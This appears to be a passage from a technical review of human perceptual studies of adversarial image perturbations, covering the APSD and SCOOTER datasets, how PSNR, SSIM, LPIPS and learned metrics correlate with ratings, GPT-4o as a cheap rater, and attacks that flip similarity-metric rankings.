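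In a later paper, *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, Bezirganyan (2023) found that LPIPS could not provide a common scale for attacks with Lp limits and attacks that limit the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness is moved around the image and how far. This counts against treating LPIPS as a universal scale, although the study did not repeat the crowd experiment.

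Researchers still use LPIPS as a substitute for human observers. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two variants of an attack at a budget of 3. SSIM is about 0.96 for both, but LPIPS is about 0.24 for the first and 0.38 for the second. The paper calls the first reasonably imperceptible and the second more apparent, which agrees with the LPIPS scores. But it also notes that JPEG compression gets lower LPIPS scores despite causing significant artefacts.

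Image sets from different papers can also have similar LPIPS but different SSIM. The *RAID* images with the same mean LPIPS as the first variant, 0.24, have a mean SSIM of only 0.63. Differences in image size or in the network used to compute LPIPS could explain some of this. Human ratings of both sets would show which score is closer to what people see.

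## Ten thousand rated attack images

The crowd study of LPIPS collected only about five judgments per image pair, too few to test a metric on single images. For the Adversarial Perturbation Stealthiness Assessment Dataset (APSD), Liu and colleagues collected 15 ratings for each of 10,586 attacked images, or about 159,000 ratings. The dataset covers only restricted attacks and has about 29 times as many images as the set from Fezza and colleagues.

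The researchers present APSD as the first large-scale data set of its kind, but their review of earlier work omits another team's large study. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), Liu, Li and colleagues tested 20 attacks with 24 metrics and gathered more than 30,000 human annotations. They found that some metrics can help attack designers, but a significant gap remains between the metrics and what people notice.

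### Photographs, attacks and observers

The 400 clean photographs in APSD come from three public collections and cover over 200 subject categories, with textures from plain sky to grass and fur. Liu and colleagues resized them to 512 by 512 pixels. They used twelve attacks in 36 settings against Inception v3, the same classifier as in the 2019 laboratory study.

| Type | Attacks | Settings | Typical perturbation |
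|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | FGSM, momentum FGSM, PGD, NES | 20 | Noise over the whole picture |
| Optimisation-based | Carlini–Wagner | 1 | Very faint noise |
| Generative | CDP, AdvGAN, GAP, GUAP | 8 | Artefacts from a generating network |
| Pixel-based | SimBA, Pixle | 4 | Large changes to scattered pixels |
| Block-based | Square | 3 | Altered square regions |

Running every setting on every photograph would give 14,400 images. The researchers dropped about a quarter of these because the attack had not changed the classifier's label. Strong gradient attacks rarely failed, so they account for the most images, and some generative settings account for the fewest.

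FGSM's budget runs from 0.005 to 0.08, or about 1.3 to 20 grey levels. This gives a PSNR range of about 24 dB, roughly half that of the 360-image set, so APSD should be a harder test because of the restriction-of-range effect.

The 60 observers were 22 to 30 years old, and about three in five already knew something about adversarial attacks. They were split into four groups of 15, and each group rated all versions of 100 photographs. Each person rated about 2,650 images, which is nearly four hours of viewing at five seconds per image. Observers saw each photograph about 26 times, so they could learn where to look for damage.

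The pictures were about 12 cm wide on the screen, and people viewed them from about 48 cm, so each pixel covered about 1.7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), the current version of the standard that the researchers cite, defines the optimal viewing distance as the one where a pixel covers 1 arcminute. Fine noise was therefore easier to see than it would be at ITU's distance.

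### A scale that continues below the threshold of visibility

Liu and colleagues replaced the usual scale's single grade for invisible changes with five grades. Observers looked at the clean and attacked images side by side for five seconds. If they saw a difference, they graded how annoying it was. If they saw none, they opened a difference map and amplified it step by step until something appeared.

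| What the observer reports | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible, even in the 20× map | 100 |
| Visible only in the 20× map | 95 |
| Visible from the 15× map | 90 |
| Visible from the 10× map | 85 |
| Visible from the 5× map | 80 |
| Visible in the image, but not annoying | 60 to just under 80 |
| Slightly annoying | 40 to just under 60 |
| Annoying | 20 to just under 40 |
| Very annoying | 0 to just under 20 |

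A difference map shows only the change between the two images. The software takes their difference and converts it to grey, weighting red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114 because the eye is not equally sensitive to each colour. A change of 19 levels in blue alone adds only about 2.2 levels to the map before amplification.

The researchers divide the scores by 100 before averaging, so the MOS can range from 0 to 1. No image's MOS reached the top level. Most of the images at 0.8 or above come from the Carlini–Wagner attack and from FGSM, mainly at its smallest budget.

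An MOS is an average rating, so a score below 0.8, the apparent boundary between invisible and visible perturbations, doesn't mean that most observers saw the perturbation. For example, if ten observers see nothing until the 10× map and give 85, while five see the perturbation at once and give 50, the MOS is 0.73. That falls in the "visible but not annoying" range, although two thirds of the observers missed the perturbation.

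### PSNR ranks the images better than SSIM

These are the correlations that Liu and colleagues report for the Lp norms and some of the full-reference metrics that need no training:

| Metric | SROCC | PLCC |
|---|---|---|
| GMSD | 0.889 | 0.790 |
| PSNR | 0.885 | 0.879 |
| L2 | 0.885 | 0.741 |
| MAD | 0.868 | 0.818 |
| SSIM | 0.827 | 0.748 |
| L1 | 0.796 | 0.730 |
| L-infinity | 0.657 | 0.292 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.615 | 0.424 |
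| L0 | 0.182 | 0.137 |

GMSD compares the strength of edges in the two images. CW-SSIM is a variant of SSIM designed to tolerate small shifts.

If scores and ratings followed a joint normal distribution, PSNR's SROCC of 0.885 would mean that it puts about 85% of randomly chosen image pairs in the same order as the observers. The figure would be about 82% for SSIM and about 74% for L-infinity.

The evidence that PSNR beats SSIM is stronger here than in the 360-image set, which used only 12 photographs. Even if we treated APSD as only 400 independent images, the 95% intervals would be about 0.86 to 0.90 for PSNR and 0.79 to 0.86 for SSIM. GMSD's lead over PSNR is too small to matter.

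The linear correlations are harder to compare because Liu and colleagues, unlike Fezza and colleagues, did not fit a curve first. PSNR's lead over L2 on PLCC again comes only from the decibel scale, and SSIM's 0.748 would probably rise with a fitted curve.

L0 had a surprisingly high rank correlation of 0.915 in the 360-image set, but it has almost none here. The pixel-based attacks explain much of the drop. They change few pixels, so their L0 is low, but Liu and colleagues note that the changes are often more noticeable than those of other attacks. SimBA, for example, uses step sizes of 0.2 and 0.8, which correspond to 51 and 204 grey levels. *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* reached a similar view about concentrated changes after evaluators rated locally condensed perturbations lower than a universal pattern added to every face. Its researchers ran the human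 test because they doubted that mean squared error could capture this kind of damage.

Liu and colleagues also tested the metrics on only the images with an MOS below 0.8 and found that they still matched human ratings poorly. They take this as evidence that people perceive adversarial perturbations very differently from traditional distortions. The restricted range of scores weakens this evidence, because it tends to lower correlations. Liu and colleagues did not report correlations for the images at 0.8 or above, which an attack paper would call imperceptible.

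### A shifted image with lower PSNR and a better rating

The researchers compare two versions of one photograph to show that PSNR is unreliable across attacks. The first is an FGSM image with a perturbation budget of 0.04. The second comes from GUAP, which trains a network to produce one perturbation for all images. The GUAP setting used here also moves the picture's content slightly.

| Image | PSNR (dB) | MOS |
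|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.35 | 0.33 |
| GUAP, spatially shifted | 27.36 | 0.58 |

The shifted image has about 26% more squared error, yet observers rated it more than a whole grade better. This is probably because PSNR penalises small shifts heavily, as with the striped pattern, while FGSM adds grain.

Neither image is stealthy, though, since an MOS of 0.33 means "annoying" and 0.58 means "slightly annoying". PSNR ranks these two visibly damaged images in the wrong order, but their scores differ by only 1 dB, which is too little to conclude much from.

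The example is also unusual within APSD, because shifted GUAP images come from just one of the 36 settings, which is among the six with the fewest images. This may partly explain why CW-SSIM does so badly despite its tolerance of shifts. PSNR's 0.885 mostly reflects attacks that leave the content in place, so it could be considerably lower on a set with more shifted images.

### What learned metrics gain from retraining

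A learned metric has parameters that its developers fit to human ratings. Liu and colleagues retrained six existing learned metrics on APSD and added their own, A2SM (Attention-based Adversarial Stealthiness Assessment Model). They used 60% of the photographs for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and kept all versions of each photograph in the same set.

A2SM works in three stages:

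1. Two networks trained on ImageNet extract features from the clean and attacked images. One is a convolutional network that captures local detail, and the other is a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of a picture to one another.
2. A2SM subtracts the combined features of the two images. It then weights the differences by how strong the perturbation is in each part of the picture and how important that part is in the clean image.
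3. It predicts a score $s_i$ and a weight $w_i$ for each position $i$ and returns the weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

AHIQ, an older metric, uses the same two kinds of network. The table compares both metrics on APSD after training on different sets.

| Metric | Training ratings | SROCC on APSD |
|---|---|---|
| AHIQ | As supplied by a software library | 0.457 |
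| A2SM | PIPAL | 0.767 |
| A2SM | LIVE | 0.770 |
| A2SM | CSIQ | 0.825 |
| A2SM | TID2013 | 0.875 |
| PSNR | None | 0.885 |
| AHIQ | APSD | 0.972 |
| A2SM | APSD | 0.978 |

No version of A2SM trained on ordinary distortions beat PSNR. The version trained on TID2013 came closest, perhaps because that set includes several kinds of noise. PIPAL, with its many restored images, was the least useful training set despite its size.

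Retraining probably helps less in most cases than it helped AHIQ, which rose from 0.457 to 0.972. A2SM has a similar design and never scored below 0.767, whatever its training set. Switching its training set from TID2013 to APSD raised its score by about 0.10, which was still enough to take it from slightly worse than PSNR to much better.

The training data matters more than the metric's design. All seven learned metrics scored at least 0.942 after training on APSD. A2SM scored only 0.006 higher than AHIQ, and it scored 0.970 without its two modules for weighting the differences.

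These scores measure performance on new photographs with familiar attacks. The test images come from the same 36 settings as the training images, and all the attacks target the same classifier. A network might learn to recognise the noise of each setting and predict that setting's usual rating. If differences between settings account for a share $b$ of the variance in MOS, a metric that did only this would have a linear correlation of $\sqrt{b}$ with the ratings, or about 0.95 when $b = 0.9$.

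A better test would leave one attack out of the training data and measure how well the metric ranks images from that attack. Liu and colleagues argue that the choice of attack affects the pattern of a perturbation much more than the choice of classifier does. If so, good results would be easier to get on a new classifier than on a new attack. Attacks on object detectors may be a further difficulty, since their perturbations tend to concentrate on the objects rather than cover the whole picture.

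Training on APSD does not carry over well to ordinary distortions either. A2SM trained on APSD has a rank correlation of 0.892 on LIVE, 0.870 on CSIQ, 0.728 on TID2013 and 0.531 on PIPAL. The versions trained on those sets score 0.976, 0.973, 0.972 and 0.875, respectively.

Like the A2SM trained on TID2013, LPIPS as normally used gets its weights from judgments of ordinary distortions. A2SM's results are therefore a reason to doubt that LPIPS would beat PSNR on a set like this, but the evidence is only indirect. LPIPS has far fewer trained parameters, and A2SM's results varied a lot with the training set.

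### Whether the difference maps favour PSNR

The amplified maps are the most questionable part of the scale. Because of masking, random noise of 2 grey levels is harder to see on a patch of gravel than on a patch of sky. A difference map removes the photograph, so both patches show the same noise on the same black background. An observer who grades by the map will give both the same score.

PSNR also gives both patches the same score, while SSIM gives about 0.94 for a perfectly flat patch and 0.999 for a strongly textured one. This difference in SSIM probably matches how people see the photographs, but it would lower SSIM's agreement with grades from the maps.

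The maps differ from PSNR, however. An observer can stop at the first bright speck, so a few large changes may lower the grade even if the average error is tiny. The maps also give less weight to blue, while ordinary PSNR weights all three colours equally.

The bias can't explain all of PSNR's success, because most images in APSD have visible perturbations. Each setting supplies at most 400 images, and most of those with an MOS of at least 0.8 come from Carlini–Wagner and FGSM (mainly one budget). So fewer than 2,400 images, or about 23% of the set, have an MOS that high, and the real share is probably much smaller. Some observers will also have used the maps on images with a lower MOS, as in the example where ten people saw no perturbation and five saw one. The cleanest test would compare PSNR with SSIM on images that nobody graded from a map.

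Researchers who rate high-quality compressed images have a similar problem with faint distortions and handle it more cautiously. *JPEG AIC2026* (2026) describes their method, now the international standard ISO/IEC 29170-3, which covers images from good quality to mathematically lossless. Observers compare distortions in both boosted and unboosted images.

*Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) describes boosting as doubling the pixel differences, enlarging the picture and making it flicker between the original and the distorted version. The doubled differences are still part of the photograph, so texture can hide them. The method is meant to estimate the scale obtained from unboosted images. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) also used results from unboosted images as the reference for judging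 how well boosting worked.

APSD has no such link between the two halves of its scale. Liu and colleagues chose the amplification for each level from "extensive empirical observations", so a step from 10× to 15× need not correspond to a five-point difference in how visible the perturbation is in the photograph. This affects linear correlations more than rank correlations, but the order can also be wrong if a perturbation is easy to see in the map and hard to see in the photograph.

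### The outlier rule and the missing baseline

Before averaging, Liu and colleagues remove ratings that they consider outliers. With $\mu_{ij}$ for observer $j$'s rating of image $i$, $\bar{\mu}_i$ for the mean and $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of its 15 ratings, the printed rule keeps a rating only if

$$|\mu_{ij} - \bar{\mu}_i| \le 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{15}}$$

The right-hand side is half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the mean. It measures the uncertainty in the average of 15 people's ratings, and single ratings vary much more than that average does. Here it equals only about 0.51 standard deviations, so if the ratings followed a normal distribution, about 61% would fall farther than that from the mean, leaving only about six of the 15.

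The rule can also remove precisely the people who noticed the perturbation. These are two invented sets of ratings:

| Ratings | Mean | Range that the rule keeps | Mean of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve of 85, three of 50 | 78.0 | 70.7 to 85.3 | 85 |
| Ten of 85, five of 50 | 73.3 | 64.7 to 82.0 | No ratings remain |

In the first set, one person in five saw the perturbation within five seconds, but the final score would be the same if nobody had. In the second, the rule would exclude every rating, leaving the image without a score. Such a split must occur somewhere among 10,586 images, so the researchers probably used a different rule from the one they printed.

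The standard they cite uses this interval only to report the precision of a mean. To screen observers, ITU counts how often each person's rating lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, or about 4.5 if the ratings are far from normally distributed. It removes all of an observer's ratings if more than 5% of them deviate this much and the deviations go in both directions. In the first invented set, the three low ratings would not count as deviations.

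The ratings look reasonably consistent. The 95% intervals for the raw scores are mostly between 0.08 and 0.18 wide, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 8 to 18 points out of 100. Liu and colleagues call this high agreement. The agreement is good enough to separate neighbouring grades of annoyance, which are 20 points apart, but the grades from the difference maps are only five points apart. The order of the stealthiest images is therefore uncertain, unless observers agreed much better on faint perturbations.

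The mix of images can also influence the grades. The ITU warns against reading most such ratings in absolute terms, because they depend on the range of quality that observers see. Someone who has just graded a picture full of altered squares may grade faint noise more leniently. An MOS of 0.8 in APSD therefore may not be equivalent to an MOS of 0.8 in an experiment with only faint perturbations.

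Liu and colleagues report no pairs of identical images, which would have helped show how often observers reported differences that weren't there. ITU (2012) includes such pairs in one of its methods for video, to check that observers understand the task and aren't answering at random. An identical pair would produce a black difference map at every amplification, so the correct score would be 100, and any score below 80 would be a false alarm. Every pair in APSD contained a real perturbation, always in the image on the right, and observers who expected to find one may sometimes have reported a difference they had not seen.

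## Ratings of recoloured and regenerated attack images

Most observers in the studies of restricted attacks could compare the attacked image with a clean copy. An attacker who recolours or regenerates a picture needs it only to pass as a genuine photograph, not to match the original. *SCOOTER*, which Fazlija and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in 2026, tested six such attacks on 346 online participants, who judged one image at a time. No attack came close to passing as genuine, and PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and twelve other full-reference metrics mostly failed to predict which attacked images people found convincing.

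### Six attacks and 346 participants

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of a picture but keeps each pixel's value, which is the largest of its red, green and blue levels. NCF recolours each segment of the picture, such as sky or grass, using colours typical of real scenes. cAdv feeds altered colour hints to a colouring network, which repaints some regions.

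The other three use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffAttack alters the model's compressed version of the picture while trying to preserve the picture's layout. AdvPP generates an image meant to keep the original's content but get a different label. ACA also alters a compressed version, but its results only vaguely resemble the originals.

All six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 classifier adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, so very small pixel changes would rarely fool it. Fazlija and colleagues selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labels correctly and that have no watermarks, filters or other obvious edits. NCF fooled the classifier on 92% of them and AdvPP on 8%. People rated only the attack images that fooled the classifier.

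The colour attacks look more extreme here than in the papers that introduced them. A robust classifier may force attacks to make larger changes, and the same attacks could be harder to spot against an ordinary classifier. The examples in the original papers may also have been chosen because their changes were subtle.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. They had to pass a colour-vision test and then pick the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, and completed six attention checks. Of 599 people invited, 346 met all the requirements, and they supplied 17,300 ratings of each kind of image.

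The scale ran from −2 (definitely modified) through 0 (unsure) to +2 (definitely real). The software chose images at random, so on average a participant would see both versions of only about one photograph.

The instructions listed filters, odd colours, noise and unusually sharp edges as modifications, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Participants were therefore looking for signs of editing and probably noticed more than someone scrolling past the same pictures would.

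### Equivalence testing with a margin of 0.2

An ordinary significance test assumes that attacked images and photographs have the same average realism rating, and measures the evidence against that assumption. A non-significant result doesn't show that attacked images look as real as photographs, because the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the averages differ by more than some margin. Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 points. They write the gap as

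$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{modified}}$$

and run two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out $\Delta \le -0.2$ and the other tries to rule out $\Delta \ge 0.2$. An attack passes only if both tests succeed at the 5% level, which leaves a gap somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2.

For example, suppose the measured gap is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06. The upper limit of 0.2 is then 2.5 standard errors away, and the attack passes. With a standard error of 0.15, the limit is only one standard error away, and the attack fails. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, so a careless researcher could call the attack imperceptible just because the sample was small.

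The six attacks had these average ratings:

| Attack | Real photographs | Attacked images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

Every attack failed the upper test, which Fazlija and colleagues take as evidence that people can tell the images apart. An equivalence test can also fail because the sample is small, so failure alone doesn't prove this. But the upper test's p-values are all 1.000 to three decimals, so a test for a gap larger than 0.2 would be highly significant.

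The revised paper adds a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, designed to fool classifiers the attacker cannot access. Fifty more people rated its images, and it failed too, with a gap of 1.01. Only 108 of its images fooled the target classifier.

Fazlija and colleagues based the margin of 0.2 on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups of participants. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 from each of the three colour experiments. In the SemAdv experiment, the group averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, all within 0.2 of the overall average of 0.92. Variation between groups is an odd basis for the margin, because a difference of 0.2 could still matter to an attacker or a defender. The choice of margin hardly affects the results, though, since even the smallest gap is five times as large.

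Comparing attacks is harder because each group of participants saw only one. The real photographs always came from the same collection, but their average rating ranged from 0.59 in the group that saw AdvPP images to 1.03 in the group that saw NCF images. People seem to have become more suspicious of real photographs when the fakes were harder to identify. SemAdv's images had a slightly higher average rating than ACA's, but the gap between real and attack images was smaller for ACA, so the order of the two depends on which measure is used.

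### Fifteen metrics compared with the ratings of single images

Fazlija and colleagues also averaged the ratings of each attacked image and, separately for each attack, calculated the rank correlation between these averages and each of fifteen full-reference metrics. They reversed the sign for metrics where a lower score means a closer match, so a positive correlation always means that images measured as closer to their originals were rated as more real.

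| Attack | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation | TOPIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 0.459 (TOPIQ) | 0.071 (SSIM) | 0.459 |
| DiffAttack | 0.267 (TOPIQ) | 0.005 (CW-SSIM) | 0.267 |
| cAdv | 0.169 (PieAPP) | −0.087 (VIF) | −0.057 |
| NCF | 0.149 (PSNR) | 0.029 (WaDIQaM) | 0.127 |
| ACA | 0.135 (TOPIQ) | 0.039 (CW-SSIM) | 0.135 |
| AdvPP | 0.097 (TOPIQ) | −0.156 (CW-SSIM) | 0.097 |

TOPIQ compares neural-network features and weights each distortion according to the picture's content. PieAPP and WaDIQaM are networks trained on human ratings, and VIF is an older metric with a hand-written formula.

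The paper gives exact correlations only for TOPIQ and for the best and worst metric on each attack, and shows the rest in a chart. The best value on each attack is still an upper limit for PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. None of the three can exceed 0.17 on cAdv, NCF, ACA and AdvPP, or 0.27 on DiffAttack. PSNR was the best metric on NCF, at only 0.149. SSIM was the worst on SemAdv, at 0.071, but this is the only attack where PSNR or LPIPS could have a moderate correlation, of at most 0.459.

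SSIM's result on SemAdv is plausible because shifting the hue leaves most edges and textures in place. Converting the images to grey before computing SSIM would also hide much of the colour change.

TOPIQ was the most consistent of the fifteen metrics, with the best result on four attacks. It does far better on ordinary distortions than on these attacks. *Performance Benchmark and Calibration*, from IQA-PyTorch, the software library that Fazlija and colleagues used, lists rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.98 for TOPIQ on four rating sets, and between 0.72 and 0.92 for LPIPS.

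These results don't contradict the high LPIPS correlation across attack types, which came from averages over many images and from observers who saw the clean image. Bad metrics could explain the poor match here, but the raters' task and the small number of ratings per image could also lower the correlations.

### Distance from the original and realism

The participants judged realism, not closeness to the original, and the two can easily disagree. If a red car fills a fifth of a photograph and an attack turns it blue, from (200, 30, 30) to (30, 30, 200), the PSNR of the whole image drops to 12.3 dB, which is very low, but the photograph would still look real. If an attack gives a greenish tint to a face that fills a twentieth of another photograph, from (200, 150, 130) to (170, 165, 130), the PSNR is 35.4 dB, but the person looks ill. PSNR ranks the two images in the wrong order for realism,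 although it measures pixel error correctly in both.

The mismatch is worst for images that an attack generates afresh. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) still reports PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and TOPIQ for its images, but notes that for NatADiff, a rival attack that starts from a class label instead of a photograph, these scores are calculated from two different images of the same class. ACA starts from a photograph, but its images resemble the originals so loosely that much of the objection still applies.

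When raters don't see the original photograph, their ratings also depend on how natural it looks. An indoor picture with yellow lighting can look edited even before an attack, which may partly explain a low rating for the attacked version. The metrics can't account for this because they measure only the difference between the two images.

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. It compared human ratings with the losses of 25 generative models, where a higher loss means an image fits the model less well. On 280 pairs of normal faces and faces with upside-down features, the median correlation between loss and rated unnaturalness was 0.24 for the original images and −0.09 for the altered ones. The median correlation between the change in loss and the change in rating from original to altered image was 0.75. For scenes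 with altered lighting, the medians were −0.15 for the originals, −0.20 for the altered images and 0.33 for the changes.

The *SCOOTER* analysis compares metric scores, which measure the change between an original and its attacked version, with ratings of a single image. A fairer test would use the drop in rating from each original to its attacked version. The released data allow this, since each original has about six ratings across the six experiments, though an average of six ratings is not very precise.

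If the missing reference is the main problem, scores that need only one image should predict realism better. There are some signs of this in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), where NCF ranked below DiffAttack and ACA on all five no-reference quality scores, as it did with the human raters. DiffAttack ranked above ACA on three of the scores and below it on two. That comparison used different images and reports only an average for each attack.

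Networks can also learn to predict realism ratings from a single image. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports rank correlations of up to about 0.66 with human ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look, and cites earlier work that reached about 0.83 for naturalness. Unlike PSNR, those networks had the advantage of training on ratings of similar images. Still, the results show that people judge realism consistently enough for a score to predict their ratings.

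### Correlations when each image has few ratings

The 17,300 ratings of attacked images are spread over 5,619 pictures. NCF produced so many successful images that those rated have fewer than two ratings each on average. So few ratings give a noisy measure of how real an image looks to people in general, and this noise lowers the correlation with any metric, an effect called attenuation.

The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the ratings. Let $c$ be the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between images, with the rest coming from differences between raters and from chance. The average of $k$ ratings then has a reliability of

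$$R_k = \frac{k\,c}{1+(k-1)\,c}$$

The metric scores contain no such noise, so the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_k}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{R_k}$ estimates the correlation that a very large number of ratings would produce. The formula is exact for linear correlations and a reasonable approximation for rank correlations.

Fazlija and colleagues don't report $c$, so the table below uses two low values, 0.2 and 0.1. Low values favour the metrics because more of the mismatch is then attributed to noise. With $c = 0.2$, for instance, NCF's 1.7 ratings per image have a reliability of 0.29, and its best correlation rises from 0.149 to $0.149/\sqrt{0.29}$, or about 0.28.

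| Attack | Ratings per image | Best observed correlation | Corrected, $c = 0.2$ | Corrected, $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 1.7 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SemAdv | 8.8 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Noise could hide a decent correlation for DiffAttack and a modest one for NCF. The corrected figures are probably a little too high for the metrics as a group, because each row starts from the best of fifteen results.

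AdvPP is the exception. It has the most ratings per image, so the correction barely changes its observed correlation of 0.097. A true correlation of 0.5 would produce that value only if $c$ were about 0.004, which would make the ratings almost pure noise. With 241 images, the 95% interval for the observed correlation is about −0.03 to 0.22. The correction raises the upper end only to 0.26 with $c = 0.2$, or 0.30 with $c = 0.1$.

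AdvPP's low correlation therefore has another explanation, and the missing reference is a good candidate. According to Fazlija and colleagues, AdvPP slightly sharpens edges and deforms objects in the background. One misshapen detail may make a picture look fake while adding little to a score for the whole image. Participants may also have hardly agreed about which AdvPP images looked fake. Anyone can check this with the released ratings by splitting each image's raters into two groups and comparing the group averages.

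A further problem with NCF is that nearly all its images got very low ratings. The average was −1.69 on a scale that stops at −2, so at least 69% of the ratings were "definitely modified". For cAdv, the same reasoning gives at least 67%. The ratings vary so little that a metric has hardly anything to predict, and more participants would not change that.

### Why the Fréchet distance ranked NCF best

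Researchers who generate images often use scores that compare a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. The best known is the Fréchet distance. It represents every image as a list of network features, then compares the averages ($m$) and covariance matrices ($S$) of the two sets:

$$\text{FD} = \|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(S_1+S_2-2(S_1S_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower distance is supposed to mean more realistic images. The kernel distance has the same purpose but compares how similar pairs of images are within and between the sets. Fazlija and colleagues computed both distances with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The last column below is derived from each attack's success rate.

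| Attack | Average human rating | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Images (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 241 |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 421 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 793 | 0.235 | 1,270 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 696 | 0.408 | 1,341 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 548 | 0.074 | 914 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 147 | 0.067 | 2,735 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the six attacks in exactly the reverse of the human order. NCF, the most conspicuous attack, also came first in a combined ranking of eight scores. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on objective quality metrics alone.

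The conclusion is reasonable, but the reversed order may reflect the number of images more than their realism. Estimates of the Fréchet distance are too high for small sets because a few hundred images are not enough to estimate a large covariance matrix. Apart from cAdv, the distance falls steadily as the number of images rises. The sets also differ in the subjects they show. NCF's set contains versions of 92% of the real photographs and AdvPP's only 8%, so AdvPP would have a considerable distance even if the attack had left its images unchanged.

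The usual estimate of the kernel distance doesn't have this bias towards large sets, and its top two attacks, SemAdv and AdvPP, are also the two with the highest human ratings. Its rank correlation with the human order is 0.43, but six attacks are too few to support a firm conclusion. A fair test of the Fréchet distance would need to use the same number of images from each attack and compare each set only with its own originals.

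### GPT-4o and newer models as raters

A full *SCOOTER* study of one attack costs about £215 ($293), so Fazlija and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, as a cheaper rater. They adapted the participants' instructions into a prompt and asked it to rate one image at a time. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $4.90.

GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs and negative ratings to 89–95% of the images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack. It did much worse on the other two attacks, giving negative ratings to only 61% of ACA images and 29% of AdvPP images. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people.

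Across the six attacks, GPT-4o's average ratings have a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human ones, which is better than TOPIQ's 0.37 but based on only six averages. Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as a rough preliminary test. A low rating is a good reason to improve an attack before paying for participants, but as AdvPP shows, a high one doesn't mean people would be fooled.

Tests of other models in 2026 asked somewhat different questions, and the results depend heavily on the model and the task:

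- *VETO* (2026) studied perturbations that protect photographs from AI editing. Five people judged whether 300 edits had succeeded, and Google's Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% of them. Alibaba's Qwen agreed on 72% of the edits for which it gave a usable answer. Pairs of people agreed with each other 82% of the time.
- *VisionQ* (2026) asked models to compare the outputs of computer-vision methods on a stated criterion. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the answer key on 69% of questions and GPT-5.3-codex on 61%. A human rater matched it on 68% of the questions that they felt able to decide.
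- *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) is closest to the *SCOOTER* task. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini judged whether photographs with artificially altered surroundings looked realistic. Gemini accepted 99% of real images but only 44% of altered ones, and agreement between the models, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.37 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study had no human raters, so it can't show which model was closest to human judgment.

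The *VisionQ* raters also agreed more with the answer key when they could see a reference image, though they were answering the same questions again. A model may likewise answer differently when it sees a reference, so its instructions need to match the human task. Repeating the GPT-4o test with a newer model would be easy because the *SCOOTER* images, human ratings and prompt are public. AdvPP would be the most useful attack to start with, since GPT-4o missed most of its images and no full-reference metric correlated above 0.1 with their ratings.

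## Perturbations aimed at the scores themselves

Most attacks target a classifier, but an attacker can also target the similarity metric. LPIPS uses a neural network, so the same gradient methods work on it. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu tested how easily a faint perturbation could reverse a metric's ranking of two images.

### How often the rankings flipped

The study kept only the 12,227 BAPPS triplets, each with a reference patch and two distorted versions, on which all five raters had picked the same version as closer to the reference. For each metric, it took the version that scored as closer and perturbed it until the other version scored closer.

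FGSM could change each pixel value by up to about 6.4 grey levels, and PGD by up to 3.8. The one-pixel attack alters a single pixel of a 64-by-64 patch and needs only the metric's scores, not its gradients. The table covers the triplets that each metric ranked correctly before the attack.

| Metric | Ranked correctly before | Flipped by FGSM | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
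| L2 | 80% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
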